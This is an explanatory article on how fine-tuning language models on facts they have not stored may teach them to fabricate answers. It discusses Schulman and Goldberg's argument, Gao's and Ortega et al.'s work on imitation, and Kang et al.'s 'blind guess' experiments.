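# How fine-tuning on facts a model does not know can teach it to fabricate

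## Base models, fine-tuning and fabricated answers

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes answer factual questions with fluent, specific and false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. One proposed cause is fine-tuning, in which developers turn a general text predictor into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers. Some of those answers depend on facts the model never stored, and imitating them may teach the model to answer even when it hasn't stored the relevant fact. A hallucination produced without a stored fact is called a fabrication.

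### Pre-training and stored facts

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, developers run it over a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make each actual next token more probable given the tokens before it. The model learns facts as a by-product, because weights that make "Florence" probable after "Dante was born in" predict the text better than weights that do not. This stage produces a base model. The facts it can produce without documents or search are its stored knowledge.

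How reliably a model recalls a fact depends heavily on how often the fact appeared in its pre-training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, using closed-book question answering, in which the model can't look anything up. For each question, they counted the pre-training documents that mention both the subject of the question and the answer (Dante and Florence, say). BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around ten thousand. The count is rough, since only a third of 300 documents checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question. Rare questions don't seem to be harder in themselves, because human annotators who were given the background text did best on exactly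 those questions. Frequency also appears to be a cause of the difference, because when the team retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents for a sample of questions, accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had previously had many.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model on invented biographies and tracked how it learned them. It first learned the general statistics (which birthplaces and employers are common), then stalled, and only later learned which attributes belonged to which people. The length of the stall grew almost in proportion to the number of people. A model at this stage can already supply a plausible birthplace for anyone, though it has not learned where that person was born.

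Newer and larger models store far more facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, checking whether each model could complete the passage a fact came from. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts with no sign of storage fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. For the strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, it was between 2% and 5%. However, developers probably favour Wikipedia in their training text, and its facts are relatively prominent, so the 2% to 5% range is a poor guide to whether models store the address of a small firm or the second author of a minor paper.

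### Supervised fine-tuning

A base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to fragments about the governor of Florida, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which was fine-tuned from the same base, replied in two sentences with Bush's name and his dates in office. Both models produced the correct fact, but fine-tuning changed the text around it.

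The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which some papers call instruction tuning or behaviour cloning. Developers collect pairs of prompt and answer and train the model to reproduce the answers. One pair, from the data that Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, has the question "Where is Benedict located?" and the answer "Hubbard County". Write q for the question and a for the answer, with tokens a₁, a₂ and so on. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

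loss = −log p(a | q) = −Σₜ log p(aₜ | q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to exactly this answer. If the model gives "Hubbard County" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.001, it is about 6.9. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The formula has no term for whether the answer is true or whether the model could have given it before training began. Any probability the model gives to a different answer raises the loss, even if that answer is also true, such as "in Minnesota".

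The sets of examples can be small. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on about 13,000 prompts at this step. Hired contractors wrote the answers, and the training went through the full set sixteen times.

### Preference training

Many developers then use preference training, which relies on judgements about which of several answers is better. In Ouyang and colleagues' version, people rank the model's answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, on the rankings. It gives each answer a score r, fitted so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers with high scores, less a penalty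 for drifting away from the SFT model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It uses the same preference formula but replaces the score with β·log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), where π(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x under the model in training, π_ref is the same probability under the SFT model, and β sets how strongly training resists drift. Lowering the loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. SFT works token by token towards one given text, as Lambert points out, whereas preference training compares whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. In principle, preference training can therefore penalise a fabrication, provided that whoever judges the answers can recognise one.

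### What the writer of an answer cannot see

People who write SFT answers rely on what they know or can look up, without knowing what the model has stored. In its post introducing ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) gave this as one reason false answers were hard to fix. It wrote that supervised training misleads the model because "the ideal answer depends on what the model knows" rather than on what the trainer knows.

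When Gekhman and colleagues asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, where Benedict is, its answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. The model had apparently stored nothing about Benedict except that the answer should be a place. Now suppose an annotator writing fine-tuning data gets the same question, checks an atlas and writes "Hubbard County". The answer is correct and relevant, and a reviewer would readily approve it. It joins thousands of other examples in the training set, some about facts the model has stored firmly. Each example pairs a question with a confident, specific answer, and the loss treats them all alike, whether or not the model has stored the fact.

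Later, a user asks the finished chatbot about another hamlet, one that the annotator's examples don't include and the pre-training text doesn't usefully cover. The best reply would be "I don't know". But the annotator knew the answer for Benedict, so the training example doesn't say "I don't know". If the model has learned from such examples to answer this kind of question with the name of a county, it will name one here too. Whether models do learn this, and how strongly, has to be tested by experiment.

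The annotator could not have avoided the problem by being more careful, because "Hubbard County" may be a bad training answer for one model and a good one for a larger model that has the fact, and developers reuse the same public datasets for many models. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) broke the answers in Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced set of conversations, into single claims. They then tested whether Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters, knew each claim that requires knowledge. By their test, the model knew 79.4% of them. Fine-tuning on these answers would therefore train it to assert the remaining claims, about one in five, which it could not consistently recall, even though people had written the answers in good faith to teach helpful answering. Developers also often take answers from another language model, whose stored knowledge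 differs from that of the model being trained.

### Three sources of false answers

Some errors are already present when pre-training ends, before any fine-tuning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a base model will produce false statements even if every sentence in its training text is true. The paper proves that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate at telling valid statements from invalid ones, since generating only valid statements in effect requires that ability. Some facts have no pattern that would help a model tell them from falsehoods. A person's name gives no hint of their birthday, for example, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. The proof also yields a bound for such facts that earlier work had established: if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should be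 expected to give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays. The result assumes that the model fits the distribution of its training text well, which excludes a model that avoids errors by always replying "I don't know".

In a related result, the small model of Zucchet and colleagues began to make overconfident predictions about people who were not in its training data as soon as it began to learn facts about individuals. Its confidence was still lower for these people than for those in the training data, so its probabilities reflected, to some extent, the difference between stored and unstored facts.

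Fine-tuning can add a habit of fabrication to these pre-training errors. Becker and colleagues describe an SFT example as both showing the model how to answer (whether to reply at all, in how much detail and how confidently) and requiring it to make particular factual claims. When the model does not already know those claims, it may carry over the manner of answering to new questions. John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg proposed this mechanism in 2023. Most benchmarks reward guessing over abstaining, which may help the habit persist. If the mechanism is right, changing the fine-tuning answers while keeping the base model fixed should change how often the model fabricates, which would not follow from pre-training errors alone.

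A model can also give a false answer about a fact that it has stored. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, a model may name the Boardwalk club when asked where the rock band Oasis played their first gig, yet fail to name Oasis when asked which band played their first gig at the club. The strongest models they tested had stored nearly all the facts but failed to recall between 26% and 34% of them directly. The test was strict, requiring a model to answer four questions correctly for each fact, two in each direction. When the models could work through intermediate text before answering, the failures dropped to 11–12%, which suggests that the facts had not been missing. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" only for answers that fill a gap in knowledge, and "semantic illusion" for a wrong answer from a model that can get the same fact right, under the same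 wording or another.

A fabricated answer and a failed recall look the same, and fine-tuning can produce both. Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned their model on new invented people. Within the first few hundred steps, its performance on the people from pre-training collapsed, while it had learned very little about the new ones. Fine-tuning on a subset of the old people did not cause this collapse. Training on unknown facts can thus make a model wrong more often by damaging its access to what it had stored, even if it learns no habit of guessing. Any test of Schulman and Goldberg's argument has to separate that damage from a learned habit of guessing.

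### How researchers test what a model knows

All of this requires deciding which facts a model knows. There is no agreed way to determine this from the weights, so researchers question the base model before fine-tuning. They usually put a few question-and-answer pairs before the question, because a base model may otherwise treat it as the start of a quiz page and continue with more questions. They ask each question repeatedly because the reply changes with the choice of pairs and the randomness in sampling. A training example is called known if the base model can produce its answer under such a test, and unknown if it cannot.

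Studies differ in how they test whether a model knows a fact. Gekhman and colleagues call a fact unknown only if the model gets it wrong in all 170 attempts. Becker and colleagues write five questions about each claim and sample two answers to each. They count the claim as known if at least two questions draw a supporting answer and no more than two draw a contradicting one. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as known if more than half of the model's gradable answers are correct on each of four questions. They count it as stored if the model meets the same threshold on either of two prompts that reproduce the original context.

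A fact that a model gets right once in 170 tries is known by the first of these standards and would almost certainly fail the other two. A lenient test of this kind keeps the unknown group fairly pure but leaves shaky facts among the known. A strict test groups weakly known facts with missing ones, so an experiment on "unknown" facts is partly an experiment on weak ones. The result also depends on how thoroughly the model is tested. When Gekhman and colleagues used fewer than their ten sets of worked pairs, the fine-tuned model later answered more of the supposedly unknown questions correctly. They describe assessing a model's knowledge as an open problem. The finding that Qwen3-4B-Base did not know one claim in five is for one model under one test, and another test would have divided known from unknown claims differently.

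## The argument of Schulman and Goldberg

The argument that John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg made in April 2023 rests on only two assumptions: that some fine-tuning answers depend on facts the model has not stored, and that the people who write the answers cannot tell which ones do. It does not depend on where a test sets the threshold between known and unknown facts.

### Schulman's talk

Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead developer of ChatGPT, presented the argument on 19 April 2023 in a public lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, which also released it as a Berkeley Talks podcast episode, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he divided hallucinations into two kinds. In the first, the model completes a pattern by leaving its uncertainty unstated, accepting a false premise in the question,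 or continuing from a mistake it has already made. In the second, it guesses wrong. Schulman did not think ignorance was the whole problem. In an interview with the podcast TalkRL, he said that language models know "a vastly superhuman amount" and still produce "plausible sounding nonsense" when people prompt them the wrong way.

In the lecture he described the model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a network of facts in which, for example, a link labelled "genre" connects *Star Wars* to science fiction. In this description, fine-tuning teaches the model a function that operates on the graph and outputs tokens. Suppose the fine-tuning data include the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". The graph already contains that fact, so the example teaches the model only to output the correct answer when asked. Now suppose the data also include a question about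 the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the answer, "Solo", is missing from the graph. The model then learns to answer without knowing the answer.

The model might learn either of two functions. Both output the fact if the graph has it. If the graph doesn't, the first outputs "I don't know", while the second outputs something of the right type, such as a likely film title. The *Star Wars* example fits both functions equally well. The Han Solo example fits only the second, because the first would output "I don't know" and the loss penalises any output except "Solo".

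When the training answer is "I don't know" but the graph contains the fact, training pushes the model toward the opposite error, withholding what it has stored. Goldberg (2023) describes this error in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* when he discusses models trained to copy GPT's answers. To teach withholding, the training answer has to be a refusal or an admission of ignorance. An ordinary wrong answer, such as calling *Star Wars* a western, would instead teach the model to contradict its graph. The Decoder reports more loosely that training with "incorrect answers" can cause the network to withhold information.

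Even a training set containing only facts the model knows would not teach it to admit ignorance, because a model that guesses when it doesn't know the answer would fit that data equally well. Schulman therefore wanted fine-tuning data to include examples of the model expressing uncertainty, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. He thought this could work because models seem able to estimate, at least for simple questions, whether they know the answer.

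### Goldberg's version, step by step

Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on language processing, wondered why developers use reinforcement learning, which is slow and expensive, when training on human-written answers seems to work well. He considered one explanation that supervised training penalises valid paraphrases of the given answer, and another that it shows the model only correct answers and gives no feedback on its own mistakes. He wrote that both depend on hypotheses that may not hold in practice. He credited Schulman with a better argument, filled in some of its steps, and claimed that it "provably holds".

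He begins by separating requests according to where the content of the answer should come from. In a text-grounded request, the user supplies the content, for example by pasting in an article and asking for a summary, or for the population of Israel according to that article. A creative request, such as one for a story, has no true answer. A knowledge-seeking request, such as "What are common causes of flu", does have one, and the model must find it in its own weights. Here the user wants either the truth or an admission that the model does not know. Goldberg's argument applies only to knowledge-seeking requests. (Many real requests are mixed. A summary may need background that the article leaves out, and a story set in wartime Lisbon contains checkable facts.)

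If the model knows the answer to a knowledge-seeking question in the training set, training associates that answer with the question, "hopefully" pushing the model to take similar steps on similar questions. If the model does not know the answer, training still makes the association, and Goldberg sees two possible results.

The model may memorise the pair. Goldberg considers this harmless but not very effective, because developers want a model that can answer any question, and the training set contains only a small sample of them. Alternatively, the model may generalise from the pair. Because it had no basis for the answer, it can learn to answer other questions without a basis too, which Goldberg describes as teaching the model to "make stuff up". This danger arises when fine-tuning works as intended, since developers want the model to generalise.

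The last step in the argument is that trainers do not know what the model knows, so they cannot remove the examples with facts it does not know. Goldberg concludes that supervised training alone cannot produce truthful answers and that reinforcement learning is required.

### How much of the argument is a proof

Goldberg gives no formal proof, and most of his premises are claims about training that could turn out to be false. The best supported is that training sets contain unknown examples, as Becker and colleagues found in Open Assistant. The premise that trainers cannot avoid such examples is weaker. An annotator working from an atlas cannot avoid them, but a developer can question the base model before fine-tuning, as the researchers in these studies did. This test is imperfect, but it could still filter out many unknown examples.

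The argument's claims about the two possible results in the unknown case also need evidence. Memorising is harmless only if storing a new pair leaves the old facts intact, and Zucchet and colleagues' small model lost much of its recall when they fine-tuned it on new people. Generalising leads to invention only when the answer cannot be worked out from the question. A reader posting as ajitvr raised this point under the essay, citing a talk in which Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, described fine-tuning a model to do arithmetic correctly. A model may never have stored the sum of two long numbers, but it can learn from examples how to add and then get new sums right. Goldberg's argument therefore works best for arbitrary facts, such as the title of a film or the location of a hamlet, which no model can learn to derive from examples.

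One part of it can be proved. Imagine a model that gives the stored answer whenever it has one. When it has none, it puts probability s on "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 1 − s over possible answers. On a known example, s makes no difference to the loss. On an unknown example, it multiplies the probability of the correct answer by 1 − s and so adds −log(1 − s) to the loss. If the share of unknown examples in the training set is u, and none of the training answers is "I don't know", the average cost of abstaining is

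extra loss = −u · log(1 − s)

With s at 0.9 and a fifth of the examples unknown, this is 0.2 × 2.3, or about 0.46 per example. The penalty disappears only if s or u is zero. Schulman's core claim is therefore that training on any unknown examples penalizes abstention, and that more of them increase the penalty.

However, the calculation assumes that the model uses the same s for every question it can't answer, including questions outside the training set, which amounts to assuming that it generalises. A model with enough capacity could instead memorise the unknown training answers, abstain on every other question it can't answer, and reach an equally low loss. The loss therefore doesn't determine which of the two a real model will do. That depends on the network, the data and the length of training. "Provably holds" is accurate for the claim that training penalises abstention on unknown examples,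 but too strong for the claim that a fine-tuned model will fabricate more.

A base model asked about an unfamiliar film may already answer with a likely title before any fine-tuning. Recalling and guessing could both consist of sampling a likely continuation, and differ only in whether the model's probabilities are concentrated on one answer. To abstain, the model would also have to check whether they are. If the base model rarely does this, fine-tuning on unknown examples has little abstention to remove and mostly preserves an existing fault. Goldberg acknowledges elsewhere in the essay that a model may never produce "I don't know" to begin with. The argument implies a large increase in fabrication only if the model had some tendency to abstain, or would have gained one from other training examples. Another reader, eminorhan, objected that OpenAI's own results for InstructGPT showed less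 hallucination after supervised fine-tuning than before it, a result that would be impossible if the argument proved that such training makes hallucination worse.

### How a true answer can teach invention

A reader called saetlan asked why the model would learn to lie when the trainers supply the true answer. The example pushes the model towards a true statement about one film, but its effect on other questions depends on how the model could have arrived at the answer. If the model didn't know the fact, it could only have guessed. The annotator's answer, "Solo", is correct, but if the annotator had written another plausible title, the model would have had no stored knowledge to check it against, and the training step would have taken much the same form. In both cases, the lesson that can transfer to other questions is to give a specific title.

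Experiments can test this by replacing the correct answers to unknown questions in the fine-tuning data with false but equally plausible ones. The model should then fabricate about as often on new questions as it does when trained on the correct answers. If the rates differ a lot, the model probably had some trace of those facts, and the test that classed them as unknown missed it.

"Lie" is a loose word for this behaviour, and Goldberg sometimes puts it in quotation marks. A liar believes one thing and says another, but a model that invents a film title has no stored title to conceal, so "bluff" is a closer word. "Lie" would fit better if the model had a usable signal that it lacked the fact and still answered confidently. Schulman observes that models can often estimate whether they know an answer, so this possibility is worth taking seriously.

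### Learning the fact by updating all the weights

A reader posting as KastanDay made a more technical objection. KastanDay understood Schulman to mean small-scale fine-tuning, which adjusts only the last layer or layers of the network and doesn't change the knowledge graph. Developers typically adjust all the weights, or use a method that needs less computing power, such as LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. Adjusting all the weights updates the graph as well as the function that reads it, so the model can learn that the film is called *Solo*. Fine-tuning would then be much like pre-training, which in KastanDay's view doesn't teach models to lie. Another reader, rama100, agreed but doubted that training only the last few layers would leave the graph unchanged.

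The model can learn the fact, especially if developers train it on the same examples many times, as Ouyang and colleagues did. This is Goldberg's memorising case. But knowing that one film is called *Solo* does not help the model with the next film it has no record of, and it can learn the habit of fabricating along with the fact.

There is some reason to expect the model to learn the habit of answering before it learns the fact. Until the model has stored the title, a training step can reduce the loss by making that title more probable after that question, or by making film titles in general more probable after questions about films. The second change helps with many examples at once instead of one. During pre-training, the small model of Zucchet and colleagues learned which birthplaces were common well before it learned who was born where. Fine-tuning may not follow the same order, since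 it starts from a network that has already learned what film titles look like. But if the model does pick up the habit first, learning the facts later would not necessarily undo it.

The comparison with pre-training doesn't support the objection either, since base models produce false statements too. Pre-training is also better suited to storing facts, because a well-known fact appears in many documents and wordings. A fine-tuning set typically contains each question only once, and further passes repeat the same words.

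KastanDay's objection is a more serious problem for Schulman's picture of a fixed graph with a separate function on top. If the same weights store the facts and produce the answers, training on "Solo" may disturb what the model had stored about other films. A fixed graph can't explain false answers that arise this way.

### Imitating someone who knows more

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) later used the label "capability misalignment" for training a model to give answers beyond what it knows. Leo Gao had described the underlying problem in 2021 in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The post covers behaviour cloning in general, meaning any training that makes a model's output match human demonstrations. A model that copies the demonstrator's manner will be too confident if the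 demonstrator knows more than it does, and not confident enough if the demonstrator knows less.

Gao's main example concerns asking for information. A person with good common sense seldom needs to ask a question about it. A model with less common sense should ask more often, but behaviour cloning trains it to ask exactly as often as the person did. It has to act without the missing information, and Gao describes what happens then with a standard identity from probability theory:

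P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) · P(h)

Here x is what the model does or writes, and h is the information the demonstrator had and the model lacks. Sampling x from the left-hand side is equivalent to drawing a value of h from the model's prior and then acting as if the model had observed that value.

To answer the question about the location of Benedict, the annotator looks up the location, h, and confidently names the place, whatever it is. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 20% to Texas and 10% to Louisiana. If it imitates the annotator perfectly, it will name Texas in a fifth of its replies and Louisiana in a tenth, and each reply will sound as certain as the annotator's. The probabilities may be reasonable, but a user will see no sign of them without asking many times and noticing that the answers vary.

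Gao thought the worst feature of this failure was that it gives no warning. Developers could in principle put everything the demonstrator knows into the prompt, but if they forget something, the model will guess. In the reverse case, which corresponds to Schulman's withholding, the model knows more than the demonstrator. It gathers information it does not need and then discards it, so its decision is no better than the demonstrator's. Gao considered this less dangerous, though it could mislead developers about what a model can do. The same model can have both problems, in different fields of knowledge.

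The post also extends the problem from gaps in knowledge to gaps in ability. Suppose a person and a model see the same sum and can each use a calculator for a small penalty. If the model is worse at mental arithmetic but copies how often the person uses the calculator, it will use the calculator too rarely, even though the person had no extra information.

Gao applied this reasoning to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which learned by imitating web text, much of it written by people who knew things the models did not. His version therefore predicts that base models also fabricate, but does not by itself imply that fine-tuning increases fabrication. That conclusion requires the further assumption that fine-tuning answers give the model fewer occasions to express doubt than it would otherwise have had. This is plausible, since developers pay annotators to answer questions, but Gao's post does not measure it.

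Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), at the AI company DeepMind, worked out in *Shaking the foundations* what an imitator does after its guess. They use a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert is told where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trains on records of the expert's choices and their results, but not on what the expert was told.

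The model predicts correctly when the expert chooses. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert has opened one, it predicts a prize. But it makes a mistake when it chooses a box itself. It picks one at random, say box 1. In all its training data, the prize was in box 1 whenever box 1 was chosen, so the model predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is still one half. It treats its own guess as evidence of where the prize is, as if an informed expert had made the choice.

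The paper's remedy is to distinguish observing an action from performing it, with performing action a written as do(a) in causal notation. An imitator that sees the expert open box 1 learns where the prize is. If the imitator opens box 1 itself without that knowledge, its choice is no evidence of where the prize is, so P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) remains one half. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling game with five options, in which a mostly reliable expert knew the best one. When the imitator treated its past choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong option in two of three runs of twenty rounds. When it treated them as its own interventions, it came to favour the best option in all three. These results match the derivation, though three runs are only an illustration.

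A language model faces the same situation within a single answer. During fine-tuning, it learns to predict each token from the question and the preceding tokens, which an informed annotator wrote. In use, the model has written the preceding tokens of the answer itself. If it has guessed the county of an unfamiliar hamlet, it may go on to name the nearest town and the local river, as a writer who had looked up the county would. This could explain how one wrong guess leads to a paragraph of consistent false details. Schulman's talk describes similar cases, in which a model continues an earlier mistake.

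Ortega and colleagues come closer to a proof than Goldberg does, but their claim is different. Their result concerns an ideal imitator that lacks information the expert had. It does not show how a real model generalises from a few thousand examples, or whether fine-tuning on unknown facts makes it fabricate more. The missing information is also of a different kind, because a model could never learn where the prize is in the next round from more records of the box game, whereas a larger model may already have stored the location of Benedict.

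## What a model learns from answers it cannot recall

Schulman and Goldberg's argument leaves open whether a real network memorises the unknown answers in its training data or generalises from them. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed that it generalises in a predictable way. On their account, a model learns from fine-tuning what kind of answer unfamiliar questions receive, then gives that kind of answer to later questions it can't answer from memory.

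### The blind guess

When the base model already knows the answer to a training question, fine-tuning only has to strengthen the link that pre-training built between the question and the answer. The model has no such link for an unknown example, so it can't lower its loss by recalling the answer. It can instead lower its loss by making the answers that are common among unknown examples more probable, regardless of the question.

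Kang and colleagues call the best distribution of this sort an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

P_unf = argmin_P Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over only the unknown examples. L is the loss, and sᵢ is the training signal for example i, which under SFT is the given answer. P is a distribution over answers that must be the same for every question, and the blind guess is the P that minimizes the total loss.

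Under SFT the loss on one example is −log P(sᵢ). Let f(y) be the share of unknown examples whose given answer is y. The average loss is then

−Σ_y f(y) · log P(y) = H(f) + KL(f ‖ P)

H(f) is the entropy of the answer frequencies, −Σ_y f(y) · log f(y), and does not depend on P. KL(f ‖ P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P is from f. It is never negative and is zero only when P equals f. The blind guess under SFT is therefore f, the frequency of each answer among the unknown examples.

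Suppose ten training questions have the form "What is X's occupation?" and are all about people the base model knows nothing about. Four of the answers are "politician", three are "actor" and three are "journalist". The table gives the average loss for several ways of answering, in nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

| What the model does on all ten questions | Average loss |
|---|---|
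| Spreads its probability evenly over 50 occupations | 3.91 |
| Politician 0.8, actor 0.1, journalist 0.1 | 1.47 |
| Politician 0.4, actor 0.3, journalist 0.3 (the blind guess) | 1.09 |
| "I don't know" 0.5, the rest split as in the blind guess | 1.78 |
| Recalls each person's occupation with certainty | 0 |

A model that starts with the even spread can cut its loss by almost three quarters without learning anything about any of the ten people. To remove the last 1.09 nats, it would have to learn ten separate facts. The blind guess gives "I don't know" a probability of zero, because that answer never occurs in the data.

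If all ten questions are relabeled "I don't know", the blind guess becomes abstention with probability 1, and its loss is zero. If only five have that label, the probability of abstention is one half. Shuffling the original ten occupations among the ten people would make most of the training answers false but would not change the blind guess.

The formula is an idealisation. It ignores even the type of question, so under it a model trained on a mix of occupations and birthplaces would sometimes answer "Lyon" when asked for someone's job. A real model can tell these questions apart, so it seems more sensible to think of one blind guess per type of question. The formula also describes only the training questions. It is a further hypothesis that the model will give the same distribution on new questions, though there is some precedent for it. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work on neural networks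 without pre-training, whose predictions drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. That constant reflects the whole training set, but they expected that in a fine-tuned language model it would reflect only the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples.

### Changing the answers to unfamiliar questions

In their SFT experiments, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, and varied only the training answers to unfamiliar questions. To decide which questions were unfamiliar, they gave the base model a few worked examples followed by each question and scored its reply. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D, the unfamiliarity score was the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct letter. On TriviaQA, which asks for short answers to trivia questions, they sampled 12 replies and counted the wrong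 ones.

The cut-offs for unfamiliar questions were generous. An MMLU question counted as unfamiliar if its score was above 0.36, meaning the model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%. A TriviaQA question counted if more than six of the 12 replies were wrong, so the base model could get up to five right. Many "unfamiliar" examples were therefore partly known, and Gekhman and colleagues would not have classed them as unknown. This matters less for the results than it might, because the team reported the fine-tuned models' behaviour on held-out questions across the range of scores instead of dividing the questions into two groups.

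The researchers built two training sets for MMLU, each with half its questions familiar to the model and half unfamiliar. In the first set, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters for both kinds of question. In the second, the answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly, but half the unfamiliar questions had the answer B and the other half had C. Both fine-tuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached half B and half C. The second model's predictions shifted towards B and C even on questions whose correct answer was A or D.

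The second training set gives the stronger evidence. Any model that doesn't know the answer would be expected to spread its guesses evenly, so the first result could have occurred without any influence from the unfamiliar examples. But nothing in the test questions makes B and C more likely than A and D, and the familiar half of the training data had no such skew, so the model must have learned its preference for B and C from the unfamiliar half.

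TriviaQA allowed a test with abstention, and here there were three training sets:

- the true answer to every question;
- the true answer to familiar questions and "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones;
- the same number of "I don't know" labels as in the second set, but placed on questions chosen at random.

The model trained on true answers gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The model trained to abstain on unfamiliar questions answered most familiar ones correctly and replied "I don't know" more often as familiarity fell. The model trained with random labels replied "I don't know" at a rate that did not depend on how familiar the question was.

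The random-label model was trained on "I don't know" as often as the other model, and only the placement of the labels differed, so frequency can't explain the difference between their results. Without this comparison, frequency alone could have explained the second result, because a model trained on the phrase thousands of times may produce it more often, including on some questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

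The blind guess also predicts the effect of the random labels. Suppose that 40% of the training questions are unfamiliar (an invented figure). If all of these are labeled "I don't know", the model gets the lowest loss by abstaining on every unfamiliar question and no familiar one. If the same number of labels is assigned at random, about 40% of each group gets them, and the model does best by abstaining on 40% of both familiar and unfamiliar questions. The abstention rate should then be the same regardless of familiarity, which matches the observed result.

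To abstain on new unfamiliar questions and answer new familiar ones, the second model needed some internal signal that separates them, and training with well-placed labels was enough to connect that signal to its replies. This gives some support to Schulman's hope that models can estimate whether they know an answer. The abstention penalty in his argument also rests on the assumption that a model treats unseen unanswerable questions like the ones it trained on, and in these experiments it largely did. How well such labels work as a remedy also depends on how many good answers the model gives up.

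For the 2025 version of their paper, Kang and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA experiment on Mistral 7B, another open model, and got similar results. They also found the same default under reinforcement learning and in reward models.

These results leave the case against ordinary fine-tuning data incomplete, because all three TriviaQA sets contained the unfamiliar questions, with different answers attached. The experiments show that the answers given to unfamiliar questions control how a model responds to similar ones. They don't show that a model trained only on familiar questions would fabricate less than one trained on the true answers to everything. The formula makes no prediction for that case, because with no unknown examples there is nothing to minimise. A model trained that way might fall back on whatever the base model did, which may well be a guess too.

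The TriviaQA results are also less detailed than the MMLU ones. They sort replies only into correct, incorrect and "I don't know", so they cannot show whether the incorrect answers occur with the frequencies the formula gives.

Longer answers showed a similar pattern, though without the controls. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 10,000 questions about the premises of films and books, using the first sentence of the Wikipedia entry as the answer. As the titles became less familiar, the model's replies kept about the same amount of detail, but more of it was false. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, which was a puppet show, it described a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The training data had always supplied a premise, so the model supplied one. (A base model might do the same, as Gao's argument about imitation would suggest.)

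### Ignoring the subject of the question

Kang and colleagues' account of the blind guess applies to questions about which the model knows nothing. They acknowledge that many real questions are partly familiar and that their account doesn't cover these well. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, studied these cases and found that training on weakly stored facts can make a model give a generic answer even when it has stored the right one.

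The first experiment was a simulation in which every fact in the fine-tuning data had also appeared in pre-training. Each fact consisted of a subject, a relation and an answer, such as a person, "occupation" and "actor". As in real text, a few subjects appeared very often in pre-training and most appeared rarely. Fine-tuning then taught the model to answer when a new question token replaced the familiar relation token. Training on the most popular subjects gave about 10% better accuracy on held-out questions than training on the least popular ones. This gap appeared even when the model could produce all the facts in their original pre-training form, and it shrank with longer pre-training. Since neither fine-tuning set contained new facts, novelty can't explain the gap; the sets differed in how firmly the model had stored their facts.

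To explain the gap, Ghosal and colleagues analysed a transformer (the standard architecture of language models) with a single layer. Such a model uses attention, a set of weights that determine how much each token in the prompt contributes to the next prediction. They define the salience of a fact with subject s, relation r and answer a as

S(s, r, a) = φ(a)ᵀ W_V φ(s)

where φ turns a token into a vector and W_V is the matrix in which the model stores its associations. Salience measures how strongly the subject alone points to the correct answer, and under the paper's assumptions its guaranteed minimum rises with the number of times the fact appears in pre-training. When the model answers a question, its prediction mixes what it has stored about the subject with what the question wording suggests, in proportion to the attention on each.

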